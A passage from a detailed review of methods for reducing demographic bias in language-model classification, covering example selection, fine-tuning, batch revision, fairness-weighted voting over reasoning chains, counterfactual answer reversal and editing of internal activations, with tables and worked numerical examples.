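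The benefit also depends on the model. When GPT-4-turbo predicted which credit-card customers in Taiwan would miss a payment, its parity ratio was 0.48 without examples and between 0.90 and 0.96 with them. But Claude 3 Sonnet's ratio on Adult fell from 0.89 without examples to 0.80 with a balanced set of four and 0.73 with four examples that were all women. Its accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.74 and 0.75 respectively, so the examples improved its income predictions but widened the gap between the sexes.

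To find out which parts of the examples matter, Hu and colleagues took one set of women and one of men and changed only the stated sex in each record.

| Records from | Stated sex | Accuracy | Demographic parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Female | 0.748 | 0.71 |
| Women | Male | 0.762 | 0.59 |
| Men | Male | 0.715 | 0.51 |
| Men | Female | 0.709 | 0.59 |

The word "female" alone moved the ratio by about 0.1 in both sets, although it added no information about how income depends on education or working hours. The other columns mattered about as much, since real women's records did better than men's records labelled as women's.

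### Flipped labels

Liu and colleagues tried a cruder change. They gave GPT-3.5 a fresh random set of 50 examples for each case, first with the correct labels and then with every label reversed. On Adult, the results were as follows:

| Examples | Equal opportunity gap | Demographic parity difference | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.483 | 0.399 | 0.898 | 0.742 |
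| 50 with correct labels | 0.271 | 0.257 | 0.899 | 0.781 |
| 50 with flipped labels | 0.037 | 0.148 | 0.682 | 0.614 |

Correct examples reduced both gaps by more than a third and made the model more accurate for men. Deleting sex from the records, without any examples, reduced the equal opportunity gap by about the same amount, to 0.273.

Flipped labels nearly closed that gap but made the classifier too inaccurate to be useful. It was right for 68% of women, whereas predicting a low income for every woman would be right about 89% of the time. Accuracy fell because high incomes are much more common in the flipped examples than in the data. In Adult, about 11% of women and 30% of men have high incomes, but in the flipped prompt 89% of women and 70% of men do, so the model predicts a high income for many more people of both sexes. On COMPAS, flipping cut accuracy to 48% for Black defendants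 and 41% for others, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Liu and colleagues report that flipping minimised both gaps on all three datasets, but in their own results for German credit, the equal opportunity gap was 0.003 with correct examples and 0.170 with flipped ones. They present the experiment mainly as evidence that the bias comes from pretraining. It is weak evidence for that too, because a model with no prior association between gender and income would also favour women after seeing examples in which they earn more.

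### Searching for a good set

Two random sets with the same composition can give quite different results. Hu and colleagues therefore developed a search, FCG, that works in four steps:

1. Divide the training records into four subgroups by sex and income, sort each subgroup into eight clusters of similar records, and keep the five records nearest the centre of each cluster. This leaves 160 candidates.
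2. Draw a set of candidates, put it in the prompt and have the model classify 60 validation records.
3. Score the set by its improvement over a prompt with no examples, giving equal weight to predictive performance and the equalized odds ratio. Each candidate's score is the average over the sets in which it appeared, and high-scoring candidates have a better chance in the next draw.
4. After ten rounds, use the candidates with the highest scores.

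With eight women and balanced labels, the searched set gave GPT-3.5 a parity ratio of 0.89, compared with 0.73 for a random set of the same kind, and an accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.75. A searched set of men reached a parity ratio of 0.77, better than the random set of women, so the choice of individual records mattered at least as much as their sex. But the validation set has only 15 records for each combination of sex and income, so one changed answer moves an error rate by almost seven percentage points, and the scores will partly reflect luck.

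Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty (2025), in *SMITE*, search for a new set for every batch of 20 cases. For each case, their algorithm retrieves the 15 most similar training records of people of the same sex. The most similar one becomes a stand-in for the case, with a known label, and the other 14 are candidates for the prompt. The search starts with one example per case. In each of ten rounds it tests every case's examples separately on the 20 stand-ins and adds another example for the case whose examples did worst. It then keeps the combined set with the lowest value of

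0.5 × error rate + 0.5 × demographic parity difference

For GPT-4o mini on Adult, the parity difference was 0.302 with no examples, 0.172 with random ones, 0.162 with the most similar record for each case, and 0.133 with the search. Accuracy was 0.71 without examples and about 0.74 with any of the three selections. Most of the improvement came from including any examples. The paper highlights a larger effect for Llama 3 70B, whose combined error fell from 0.246 with random examples to 0.148 with the search. But by the paper's formula, Llama's error rate of 0.242 and parity difference of 0.148 give a combined error of 0.195.

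The extra improvement requires many model queries, up to 210 for a batch of 20 cases with the algorithm as written. The decision about one person can also depend on who else is in the batch, because the whole batch shares one set of examples.

### Neighbours with a chosen share of positive labels

Cherepanova and colleagues developed the most controllable method, in the low-label setup described earlier for soft prompts. For each person being classified, the method uses the most similar records of people of the same sex as examples. The labels are the model's own earlier answers, so the examples need no true labels. The deployer sets the share of positive labels among the examples separately for women and men. If the shares are 0.9 for women and 0.3 for men, a woman's prompt contains mostly women labeled as high earners, while a man's prompt contains mostly men labeled as low earners.

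The researchers tried shares of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 for each sex, which makes 36 pairs. Raising the share for one sex raised the rate of positive predictions for that sex on every dataset and model. On Adult, raising the share for women could push their rate above men's. Adjusting the two shares therefore has some of the same effect as adjusting λ in fairness regularisation.

As with instructions and soft prompts, the researchers picked the version with the best accuracy among those with a parity ratio of at least 0.9 on the test set, so the ratios are probably somewhat flattering. These are the results for Mistral 7B:

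| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Parity ratio before | Parity ratio after | Equalized odds ratio before | Equalized odds ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| German credit | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| ACS Coverage | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| ACS Income | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.59 |

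The method reached a parity ratio of 0.9 for all 12 combinations of model and dataset, including Mistral on Adult, where searching for an instruction had only reached 0.55.

On ACS Income, parity became almost perfect with no loss of accuracy, but the equalized odds ratio fell from 0.89 to 0.59. The cause is probably the difference in base rates, as with the instructions found by search. Suppose 50% of men and 40% of women have high incomes, and a classifier ranks everyone correctly but predicts a high income for the top 45% of each sex. It misses a tenth of high-earning men and no high-earning women, and wrongly predicts a high income for 8% of low-earning women and no low-earning men.

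The share of positive labels no longer controlled the model's decisions when the researchers kept the same shares but chose the examples at random. On Adult with Llama 3 8B, parity was lower and more variable, and a higher share of positive labels for women no longer raised their rate of positive predictions. Apparently, the labels influence the decision only when the examples resemble the case being decided. This may also explain why balanced random sets give such uneven results.

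The method is group-aware because it chooses examples by sex. A later section covers the legal limits on group-aware methods. A man and a woman with otherwise identical records get different prompts, so the method can make a model fail the counterfactual test. The method also takes about 60 GPU-hours per model and dataset, compared with 35 for the search over instructions.

### Conventional methods with all the data

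The studies so far mostly compare prompts with other prompts. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, from April 2026, instead compares eight ways of choosing examples with eight conventional fairness methods. It tests them on Adult and COMPAS, each with sex or race as the sensitive attribute, and on the Taiwanese credit data, with sex or age.

The conventional methods cover pre-processing, in-processing, post-processing and combinations of several models. The researchers applied each to four kinds of classifier, trained on 80% of the data. GPT-4o mini instead received 16 examples in its prompt. The researchers tested eight selections of examples: a random set, a set with flipped labels, Hu and colleagues' three compositions, and the same three with the FCG search.

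Averaged over methods and tasks, the conventional approach had a 48% smaller demographic parity difference, a 60% smaller equal opportunity gap and a 52% smaller average odds difference (the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates). Its accuracy was 11% higher (about 76% compared with 69%). The advantage was statistically significant in 13 of 18 fairness comparisons and 20 of 24 predictive performance comparisons.

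The outcome was the same when the researchers repeated the two Adult tasks with more capable models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Across these models, the conventional methods still had parity differences 49% smaller for sex and 60% smaller for race, and were 8% to 9% more accurate. With sex as the attribute, GPT-5 was 83.3% accurate with no examples and averaged 75.0% over the eight selections, so the examples generally made it less accurate on this task.

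### Balanced test sets

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* also suggests that earlier work got better results because researchers tested on artificially balanced data. Hu and colleagues, for example, used 512 test records split equally among high-earning women, low-earning women, high-earning men and low-earning men.

Balancing makes demographic parity much easier to achieve. Take a classifier with a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.1 for both sexes. In the real Adult data, where about 30% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, it predicts a high income for 28% of men and 17% of women. In a balanced test set, where half of each sex has a high income, the same classifier predicts a high income for 40% of both.

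When the researchers moved the same prompting methods from a balanced sample of Adult to a random one, the demographic parity difference rose by 138%, the equal opportunity gap by 50%, and the average odds difference by 36%. The first increase is expected from the arithmetic. The other two are more doubtful, since changing the mix of labels should not systematically change error rates within a group. The whole increase in the equal opportunity gap came from the task on race, where a random sample of 512 contains only about a dozen high earners who are not white, so the measured gap will often be large by chance.

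The criticism clearly applies to Hu and colleagues, but not to every favourable result. Cherepanova and colleagues drew their 1,000 Adult records without balancing them. Liu and colleagues' Adult test set cannot have been balanced either. GPT-3.5 recognised 36% of the high-earning women in it and predicted a high income for 6.5% of all the women. If half the women had been high earners, the second figure would have been at least 18%.

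### The best of each side

Few deployers need an average over methods, because they would choose only one, and it would not be flipped labels, which gave an accuracy of 44% on COMPAS with race. The table therefore shows, for each task, the method with the lowest average odds difference on each side.

| Task | Conventional: accuracy | Average odds difference | Parity difference | Chosen examples: accuracy | Average odds difference | Parity difference |
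|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.826 | 0.026 | 0.105 | 0.817 | 0.026 | 0.088 |
| Adult, race | 0.847 | 0.017 | 0.062 | 0.804 | 0.035 | 0.056 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.609 | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0.640 | 0.028 | 0.015 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.605 | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.604 | 0.118 | 0.111 |
| Credit, sex | 0.813 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.639 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| Credit, age | 0.804 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.653 | 0.033 | 0.006 |

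The conventional methods are ahead of the prompted model on four of the six tasks. The exceptions are Adult and COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute. On Adult, the two approaches are nearly tied, though the prompted model identifies fewer of the high earners. On COMPAS, prompting with a random balanced set of examples did slightly better than the best conventional method. The prompted model is not usable on the credit data, because predicting that every customer will pay is right about 78% of the time.

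Choosing the best methods after seeing the results makes both sides look better than they are. The conventional figures are also averages over four classifiers, so a deployer who chose the best classifier as well might do better still. The objection therefore holds on most tasks, but is weaker than the averages suggest. It also doesn't cover the method with the strongest results of its own, selecting neighbours with a chosen share of positive labels, which was not among the eight.

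### Fine-tuning on the full training set

Conventional classifiers have an advantage partly because they learn from more data. A classifier for Adult is trained on more than 35,000 labelled records, while the prompt contains 16. To remove this difference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, on the full training sets, once with the original data and once after each of three pre-processing methods. Correlation tuning (CoT) reduces the correlation between group and label, LTDD removes the parts of other columns that are associated with the group, and FairMask uses a model's estimate to adjust the recorded group.

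Fine-tuning on pre-processed data reduced the three fairness gaps by 42% to 54% and raised accuracy by 11% compared with prompting. It also reduced the gaps by about 40% compared with fine-tuning on the original data, but lowered accuracy by about 2%. The effect was largest on COMPAS with race as the protected attribute. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4o mini had an equal opportunity gap of 0.618, compared with 0.236 for conventional classifiers with no fairness method. With correlation tuning, its gap was 0.051 and its F1 score was nearly the same.

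Here a classical method clearly carries over to a language model, and the result is more encouraging than that of resampling GPT-3.5's data. But some of the low gaps are misleading. With LTDD on Adult, GPT-4o mini had a parity difference of only 0.017 because it predicted a low income for almost everyone.

The paper concludes that fine-tuning has only a limited advantage over conventional methods. None of the 18 fairness comparisons significantly favoured it, and training took about an hour and cost about $8 per task and method. Here too, the best version looks better than the average. On the Adult dataset with sex as the protected attribute, GPT-4o mini with FairMask had an accuracy of 0.867 and an average odds difference of 0.024, while no conventional method had an accuracy above 0.849 or an average odds difference below 0.026. The lead in fairness is tiny and may not be repeatable, because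 the researchers tested each fine-tuned model three times on the same data instead of training it again on new splits.

### Few labels and free text

The conventional methods in this comparison had thousands of labelled records. Cherepanova and colleagues also tested the decision trees mentioned earlier, which learned from only 50. The trees had an accuracy of 0.76 and a parity ratio of 0.57 on Adult, and 0.75 and 0.85 on ACS Income. Mistral with chosen neighbours did better on both measures on these two datasets and on ACS Coverage. On German credit it was closer to parity, but its accuracy was 0.57, compared with 0.66 for the trees.

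With 50 labels, then, choosing examples can beat a conventional method. But the comparison somewhat favored the language model, because the descriptions of typical cases in its prompt came from training records whose labels were not used to train the trees. The number of labels conventional methods need to do better probably varies by task. In Xian and colleagues' experiment on Adult, using the original columns began to outperform using a language model's answers at about 1,000 records.

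All six tasks in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* use tabular data, which suits conventional classifiers. The results therefore do not show whether well-chosen examples would beat a classifier trained on free text.

There is little evidence from data other than tables. In *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL 7B eight examples to help it detect glaucoma in eye images with clinical notes. Their method, FADS, selects similar cases in equal numbers from each combination of group and diagnosis. The difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups, averaged over gender, race and ethnicity, was 9.9 percentage points without examples, 6.1 with random examples, 7.5 with the most similar ones and 5.8 with FADS.

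Selecting examples by similarity alone did worse than random selection, mainly because it widened the gap between ethnic groups to 15 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to demographic imbalance among the selected examples. FADS barely improved on random selection, and even that improvement is uncertain because the paper reports the same figures for similarity selection in one table and for FADS in another. In a further test of the gap between races, FADS did worse than random selection with a pool of 2,500 cases and the same with 5,000. For free text, a deployer with labelled data has better evidence for correcting the model's scores or training a small classifier on its answers.

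## Rules for revising and combining answers

A deployer who receives only text from a model can set a rule for turning its answers into decisions without changing the prompt or the model. The rule may have the model revise a batch of its own answers, or it may combine several answers about the same case. Correcting the model's score requires access to token scores. *COFT* (2026) also requires them because, at every token the model writes, it blends the scores for the original prompt with those for a version that masks sensitive words.

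### Revising a batch of 40

Cherepanova and colleagues had Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B revise their own predictions on the four tabular tasks described earlier.

1. The model receives 40 records and predicts a label for each.
2. It works out the share of positive predictions for women and for men.
3. If the shares differ by more than 15 percentage points, it looks for people near the "decision boundary" in both groups and changes their labels to bring the shares closer.

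A model that decides several cases together can count its decisions for each group, unlike one that decides each case separately. The method requires each person's group but no true labels. It also has an advantage over reversing text answers at random because the model can choose the most borderline cases, although it has no numerical score for ranking them.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Parity ratio before | Parity ratio after | Equalized odds ratio before | Equalized odds ratio after |
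|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Adult | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Claude, German credit | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Claude, ACS Coverage | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Claude, ACS Income | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Llama, Adult | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Llama, German credit | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
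| Llama, ACS Coverage | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama, ACS Income | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Claude nearly reached parity on Adult, but its accuracy fell to 0.73, lower than a classifier would get by predicting a low income for everyone. On ACS Coverage, parity got slightly worse with both models. The paper does not explain why. The size of the original gap is not the reason, because the ratios on ACS Income started at a similar level and improved.

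### Near-identical applicants in different batches

Suppose a bank uses this method on batches of 20 men and 20 women. Two women with almost the same record apply, and the model narrowly rejects both at first. In the first woman's batch, the model has approved 10 men and 5 women, a gap of 25 points, so the method approves three more women, including her. In the second woman's batch, the model has approved 9 men and 7 women. The gap is only 10 points, so she stays rejected. The bank could explain her rejection only by who else was in her batch.

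Cherepanova and colleagues acknowledge this conflict with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. Small batches make it worse. A batch of 40 Adult records contains about 13 women and 27 men. Even if the model gave a positive prediction to 25% of each sex in the long run, the gap between their rates would exceed 15 points by chance in roughly three batches out of ten. With 400 records, that would happen in about one batch in a thousand. The bank could count the approvals with ordinary software, since a language model may miscount a list that long.

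A fixed threshold for each group, set once on a large sample, removes the influence of the batch. The two women would then get the same decision if they had the same score, though a man with that score might get a different one. When base rates differ, demographic parity requires some such differences between men and women, whatever method the bank uses. Differences between women with the same score come only from correcting the rates batch by batch.

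### Weighting reasoning by its fairness

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can reach different answers on different attempts. Developers often sample several of these reasoning chains and take a majority vote on the answer, which tends to improve accuracy. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to give fairer chains more weight in the vote. Unlike the reward models in the earlier section on training, this one leaves the language model unchanged.

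The researchers had four Llama models answer 4,395 questions from the BBQ bias benchmark, which produced 255,000 reasoning steps. GPT-4o-mini labelled 53,500 of these steps as biased and the rest as unbiased. The researchers then trained a one-billion-parameter model to predict the labels. A deployer needs no labelled cases to apply this model to another model's written reasoning.

For each new case, the reward model gives every step a score between 0 and 1, and the chain's score r is the average. The weight of chain k in the vote is

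w(k) = exp(r(k) / τ) / Σ exp(r(j) / τ)

where the sum runs over all the chains. The temperature τ controls how much fairness counts. A high τ gives an ordinary majority vote, and a τ close to zero leaves the decision to the fairest chain.

Suppose five chains assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. Three cite statistics about the defendant's race and conclude that the risk is high. The other two discuss only the criminal record and conclude that the risk is low. The scores in this example are similar to those Hall and colleagues report for real chains.

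| Chain | Answer | Fairness score | Weight at τ = 0.8 | Weight at τ = 0.2 | Weight at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 2 | High | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 3 | High | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 4 | Low | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| 5 | Low | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Total for "high" | | | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

A plain majority vote gives "high", as does the weighted vote at τ = 0.8. At τ = 0.2, the weighted vote gives "low". If all five chains had produced "high", no value of τ could have changed the decision.

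Hall and colleagues sampled 32 chains per case from Llama 3.2 3B, with τ set to 0.2. They tested the vote on COMPAS, Civil Comments and a four-occupation version of Bias in Bios. It reduced the gaps in error rates on every task, compared with both a single chain and a plain majority vote, without a significant loss of accuracy. They report that the false positive gap between Black and white defendants fell by 25% to 75%, and that the gender gap on Bias in Bios fell by more than 20%. A fairness instruction sometimes helped too, but it lowered accuracy substantially.

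The weighted vote made its largest absolute improvement on comments that mention Christians or Muslims. The gaps in true and false positive rates added up to more than 60 percentage points with a single chain or a plain majority vote. The weighted vote reduced the total by more than ten points, but the disparity remained large.

The reward model also worked on reasoning by Mistral 7B, which was not used in its training, but less consistently. On COMPAS, the combined gap was smaller than with a majority vote, but the gap in true positive rates was larger. The researchers set τ to 0.01 for Mistral, which gives a chain with a score of 0.93 about ten billion times the weight of one with 0.70. The procedure therefore mostly selects the one or two highest-scoring chains rather than combining votes.

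The labels are the weakest part. Three of the researchers checked samples of 100 steps, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 75%, while they agreed with each other on 88%. Hall and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but most steps are unbiased, so agreement by chance is likely. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, averaged only 0.23 between GPT-4o-mini and the humans, compared with 0.61 among the humans. Language models can do better at this task. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025), an LLM judge was the best of six methods for detecting bias in written reasoning, with an average F1 score of 0.84.

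GPT-4o-mini tended to label any mention of a group as biased, and the reward model learned some of this tendency. In one COMPAS case, the reward model gave 0.744 to a chain that cited a statistic about African-American defendants but leaned towards low risk because of a short criminal record. It gave 0.745 to another chain that used the defendant's demographics in its final assessment and concluded that the risk was high. Failing to detect bias is the more serious error in hiring, where models have favoured one race without mentioning race in their reasoning. A reward model that reads only the text has nothing to penalise in such a chain, and Hall and colleagues expect theirs to miss subtle bias.

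Asking a model to write out its reasoning can also create unfairness that the vote then has to undo. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) ran three open models on Adult, COMPAS and credit records with reasoning on and off, and changed only the person's sex or race. The change altered 1.7% of decisions without reasoning and 8.6% with it. Reasoning removed 620 of these reversals and created 3,508. With reasoning, the demographic parity difference rose in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, fell in four and stayed about the same in one. Young and Matthews likewise found that step-by-step reasoning made four of their five triage models more sensitive to the patient's gender and name.

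The weighted vote handles each applicant separately, so the bank's two women could no longer receive different decisions because they were in different batches, though they still could by chance. If each chain has a 60% probability of approving either woman, using one chain for each gives them different decisions 48% of the time. A majority vote over 32 chains reduces that to about 22%. A very low τ probably loses much of this benefit, because the result then depends on very few chains.

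The rule uses no information about group rates and sets no target for them. It can narrow a gap caused by stereotypes in the reasoning, but not one caused by differences in the records.

### Submitting the same case under other attributes

The counterfactual test can also be used to revise a model's answers. In *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries*, Gregio, Pons and colleagues (2025) submitted each COMPAS record to Llama 3 8B in eight versions, one for each combination of two sexes, two races and two degrees of criminal charge. If fewer than 90% of the answers matched the answer to the original record, they treated that answer as biased and reversed it.

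They tried eight prompts, each with four demonstrations. Averaged over these prompts, the differences between Black and white defendants changed as follows:

| Difference between groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of predicted reoffending | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| True positive rate | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Precision (share of positive predictions that are right) | 0.10 | 0.17 |

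Accuracy was 0.66 before the rule was applied and between 0.64 and 0.68 after, depending on the agreement threshold. These are good results for a method that needs no labels or training, but the rule is hard to justify.

Suppose the model answers "will not reoffend" for seven of the eight versions. A defendant who matches one of those seven has an agreement rate of 7/8, or 0.875, which is below 0.9, so the rule changes the answer to "will reoffend". For a defendant who matches the eighth version, the rule changes the answer from "will reoffend" to "will not reoffend". The rule reverses all eight answers whenever they are not unanimous, so two defendants who differ only in race and had opposite answers before will still have opposite answers afterwards, and the rule cannot improve the result of the counterfactual test.

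Reversing answers that depend on race can still shrink the gap between groups. Suppose race alone decides the answer for 20% of defendants in each group: the model predicts reoffending if the record says "African-American" and no reoffending otherwise. Among the rest, it predicts reoffending for 40% of Black defendants and 30% of white ones. The overall rates are then 52% and 24%, a gap of 28 points. Reversing the answers for the first 20% changes the rates to 32% and 44%, a gap of 12 points in the opposite direction. Gregio and colleagues report absolute differences, so this would appear in their results as an improvement from 0.28 to 0.12.

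A majority vote over the versions is a better rule. People whose records differ only in race and sex then get the same decision, as long as the model answers consistently and the deployer breaks ties the same way for everyone. The versions in the vote should not vary the degree of the charge, which is not a sensitive attribute and may be a legitimate reason for a different prediction. In the example, the vote would reduce the gap to the 8 points that come from the rest of the records. It cannot reduce the gap further, because it has the same effect as hiding race and sex from the model. In free text, the deployer would also have to find and change every sign of group membership.

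### Steadier decisions and their price

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) rewrote consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, based on the writer's supposed age, education, social status and location. GPT-4o-mini then decided whether each complaint deserved money, and two versions of the same complaint received conflicting decisions 4.1% of the time. Priest then had the model rewrite every version in three standard styles and took the majority decision across the three. Conflicts fell only to 3.6%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

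Rewriting every complaint in one plain style cut the gap in remedies between college-educated and less educated writing styles by 94%, but individual decisions did not become detectably more consistent. The gaps between groups were small to begin with, at less than one percentage point in the share of complaints that received money.

Calling a model repeatedly is more useful when the same input gives different results. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had two recent OpenAI models score 572 unchanged CVs seven times. On average, 1.7% of GPT-6.1 Sol's suitable-or-unsuitable labels differed from the CV's most common label, as did 5.6% of GPT-6 Luna's. The shortlists were much less stable. In a typical run, GPT-6.1 Sol's top five for a job left out 18% of the candidates with the five best average scores, and GPT-6 Luna's left out 30%. Averaging several runs would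 therefore help employers who rank candidates more than those who only need a label.

At the prices Ul Haq and colleagues paid for screening CVs, 1,000 cases would cost:

| Rule | Calls | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per case | 1,000 | $0.79 | $9.65 |
| Vote over two sexes and two races | 4,000 | $3.16 | $38.60 |
| Vote over 32 reasoning chains | 32,000 | $25.28 | $308.80 |

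Long reasoning would take more computation, and the fairness scores require running a second, much smaller model. Batch revision needs the fewest calls, about 50 for 1,000 cases (one to predict and one to revise each batch of 40), although each call is much longer. It is also the only one of these rules that aims directly at equal group rates, and the only one that lets other applicants affect a person's decision.

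## Editing the model's internal representation of group

A deployer with access to a model's weights can also edit its activations while it runs. As the model processes a résumé, each layer computes activations for every token, and these may encode the candidate's race or sex. The deployer can change the part that encodes race or sex before the next layer uses it, without retraining the model or changing the prompt.

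Deleting names and pronouns from the text would be simpler, but other details still reveal the group. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, models inferred ethnicity from the languages listed on anonymised résumés, and gender from hobbies. *Calibrated?* (2026) notes that narrative style or family history in medical records can similarly reveal a patient's identity.

### From fair representations to linear erasure

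The idea of editing a model's representation of group predates prompted models. In fair representation learning, a developer trains an encoder, a network that turns each record into a list of numbers, so that the list is useful for the task but does not reveal the person's group. One way is to train the encoder against an adversary that predicts group from the list, rather than from a classifier's score as in Zhang and colleagues' method. Anyone can then train an ordinary classifier on the lists.

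Linear erasure works on the output of an already trained encoder. In iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and others introduced in 2020, the developer trains a linear classifier to predict the group from the activations, removes the direction that the classifier relies on, and repeats both steps until a new classifier does no better than chance. Because linear projection can miss nonlinear signs of group, *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) adds nonlinear features to the activations before applying INLP to recommendations by language models.

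INLP often removes far more than it needs to. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at the group if, and only if, every group has the same average activations. It is therefore enough to equalise the averages. Their method, LEACE, does this with the smallest possible average change:

1. Whiten the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction.
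2. Remove the directions in which the group averages differ.
3. Undo the whitening.

In a test of erasing part-of-speech information from BERT, a small language model from 2018, INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds and still left some of the information, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

Erasing gender from BERT's activations on Bias in Bios lowered an occupation classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and reduced the typical gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. But retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised the gap to 0.158, reversing about two-thirds of the improvement.

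In that experiment, the edit changed one vector per biography, which then went to a separate classifier. A prompted model has many more layers and tokens to edit, and a later layer can recover the group from tokens that the edit missed. Belrose and colleagues report that applying INLP at several layers turns a model's output into gibberish. LEACE changes the activations little enough to be applied at every layer, provided the developer fits each layer's edit on activations that the earlier edits have already changed. Belrose and colleagues did this with models of up to 30 billion parameters, but only to remove information about parts of speech.

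Many recent methods take a simpler approach and remove the direction of the difference between two groups' average activations. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is a special case of LEACE in which the activations are already centred and whitened.

### A race subspace learned from swaps

Nguyen and Tan looked for the part of the activations through which race affects a decision. They used the same two small models and fictional applicants as in their prompting experiments.

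1. They pair two applicants, a target and a source, with different names and qualifications.
2. They ask the model about the target's qualifications under the source's name, and record the decision.
3. They run the model on both original applicants and copy part of the source's activation into the target's:

   new activation = target's part outside the subspace + source's part inside the subspace

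4. They adjust the subspace, a set of directions, until the swap produces the decision recorded in step 2 as often as possible.

The method, called distributed alignment search, trains on the model's own decisions, so it needs no true labels. For Gemma 2B's admissions decisions, the researchers used 2,000 training examples and a subspace of 500 dimensions out of 2,048. At layer 10, on the last token of the prompt, the swap produced the intended decision for 85% of test pairs, compared with about 50% by chance.

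They then used the subspace to reduce bias in two ways. Averaging replaces each applicant's values inside the subspace with the average across applicants. Projection sets those values to zero. Both methods edit only one layer and one token. The table gives the change in the acceptance rate, in percentage points, and the BiasScore, which measures how much decisions vary with the name.

| Model and task | BiasScore before | BiasScore, averaging | Change in acceptance | BiasScore, projection | Change in acceptance |
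|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 | +5.0 | 2.60 | +7.6 |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 | +2.3 | 0.00 | −64.4 |
| LLaMA, admissions | 14.20 | 9.58 | +1.1 | 9.48 | −12.7 |
| LLaMA, hiring | 26.79 | 37.84 | −12.5 | 0.00 | −69.4 |

Averaging reduced Gemma's bias by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. Projection did better in admissions, but in hiring it made both models reject everyone. Removing 500 random directions also made Gemma reject everyone in both tasks, so the size of the edit may have caused the rejections. Projection also sets values to zero, which may be further than an average from the values that normally occur in the model.

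LLaMA responded less well. In hiring, averaging raised its acceptance rate for White names from 50% to 85% and lowered the rate for Asian names from 83% to 20%, which reversed the bias and made it larger.

Nguyen and Tan also tested whether the subspace from Gemma's admissions task works for other tasks and prompt formats. In hiring, averaging cut the BiasScore from 7.28 to 2.67 with little change in acceptance. They count this as a success, but removing a random subspace cut the score to 3.95, so much of the improvement may have nothing to do with race. When they presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list, averaging reduced the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging worked no better than replacing the layer's entire activation with an average.

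Transfer in the opposite direction sometimes worked better. A subspace learned from lists lowered the BiasScore on ordinary text from 10.94 to 6.44 and barely changed acceptance. LLaMA's subspaces did not transfer usefully to any other setting.

### Moving every activation to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks used a much smaller edit in many more places. They took the short synthetic scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues, in which only the person's demographics vary, and computed one direction for race and one for gender at every layer:

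1. Average the activations for each of the two groups, and subtract one average from the other.
2. Divide each number in the difference by the standard deviation of that number across activations, a simple form of whitening. Scale the result to length 1 to get the direction u.
3. Project both group averages onto u and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model runs, change every activation v so that its projection onto u equals b:

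   edited v = v − (projection of v onto u − b) × u

This is affine concept editing. The model applies it to every token at every layer, for race and gender together.

Suppose a layer's activations contain only two numbers. They average (5, 3) for White names and (2, 1) for Black names, with standard deviations of 4 and 2. The averages differ by (3, 2). Dividing by the standard deviations gives (0.75, 1), and scaling to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The projections of the two averages onto u are 5.4 and 2.0, so the midpoint is 3.7.

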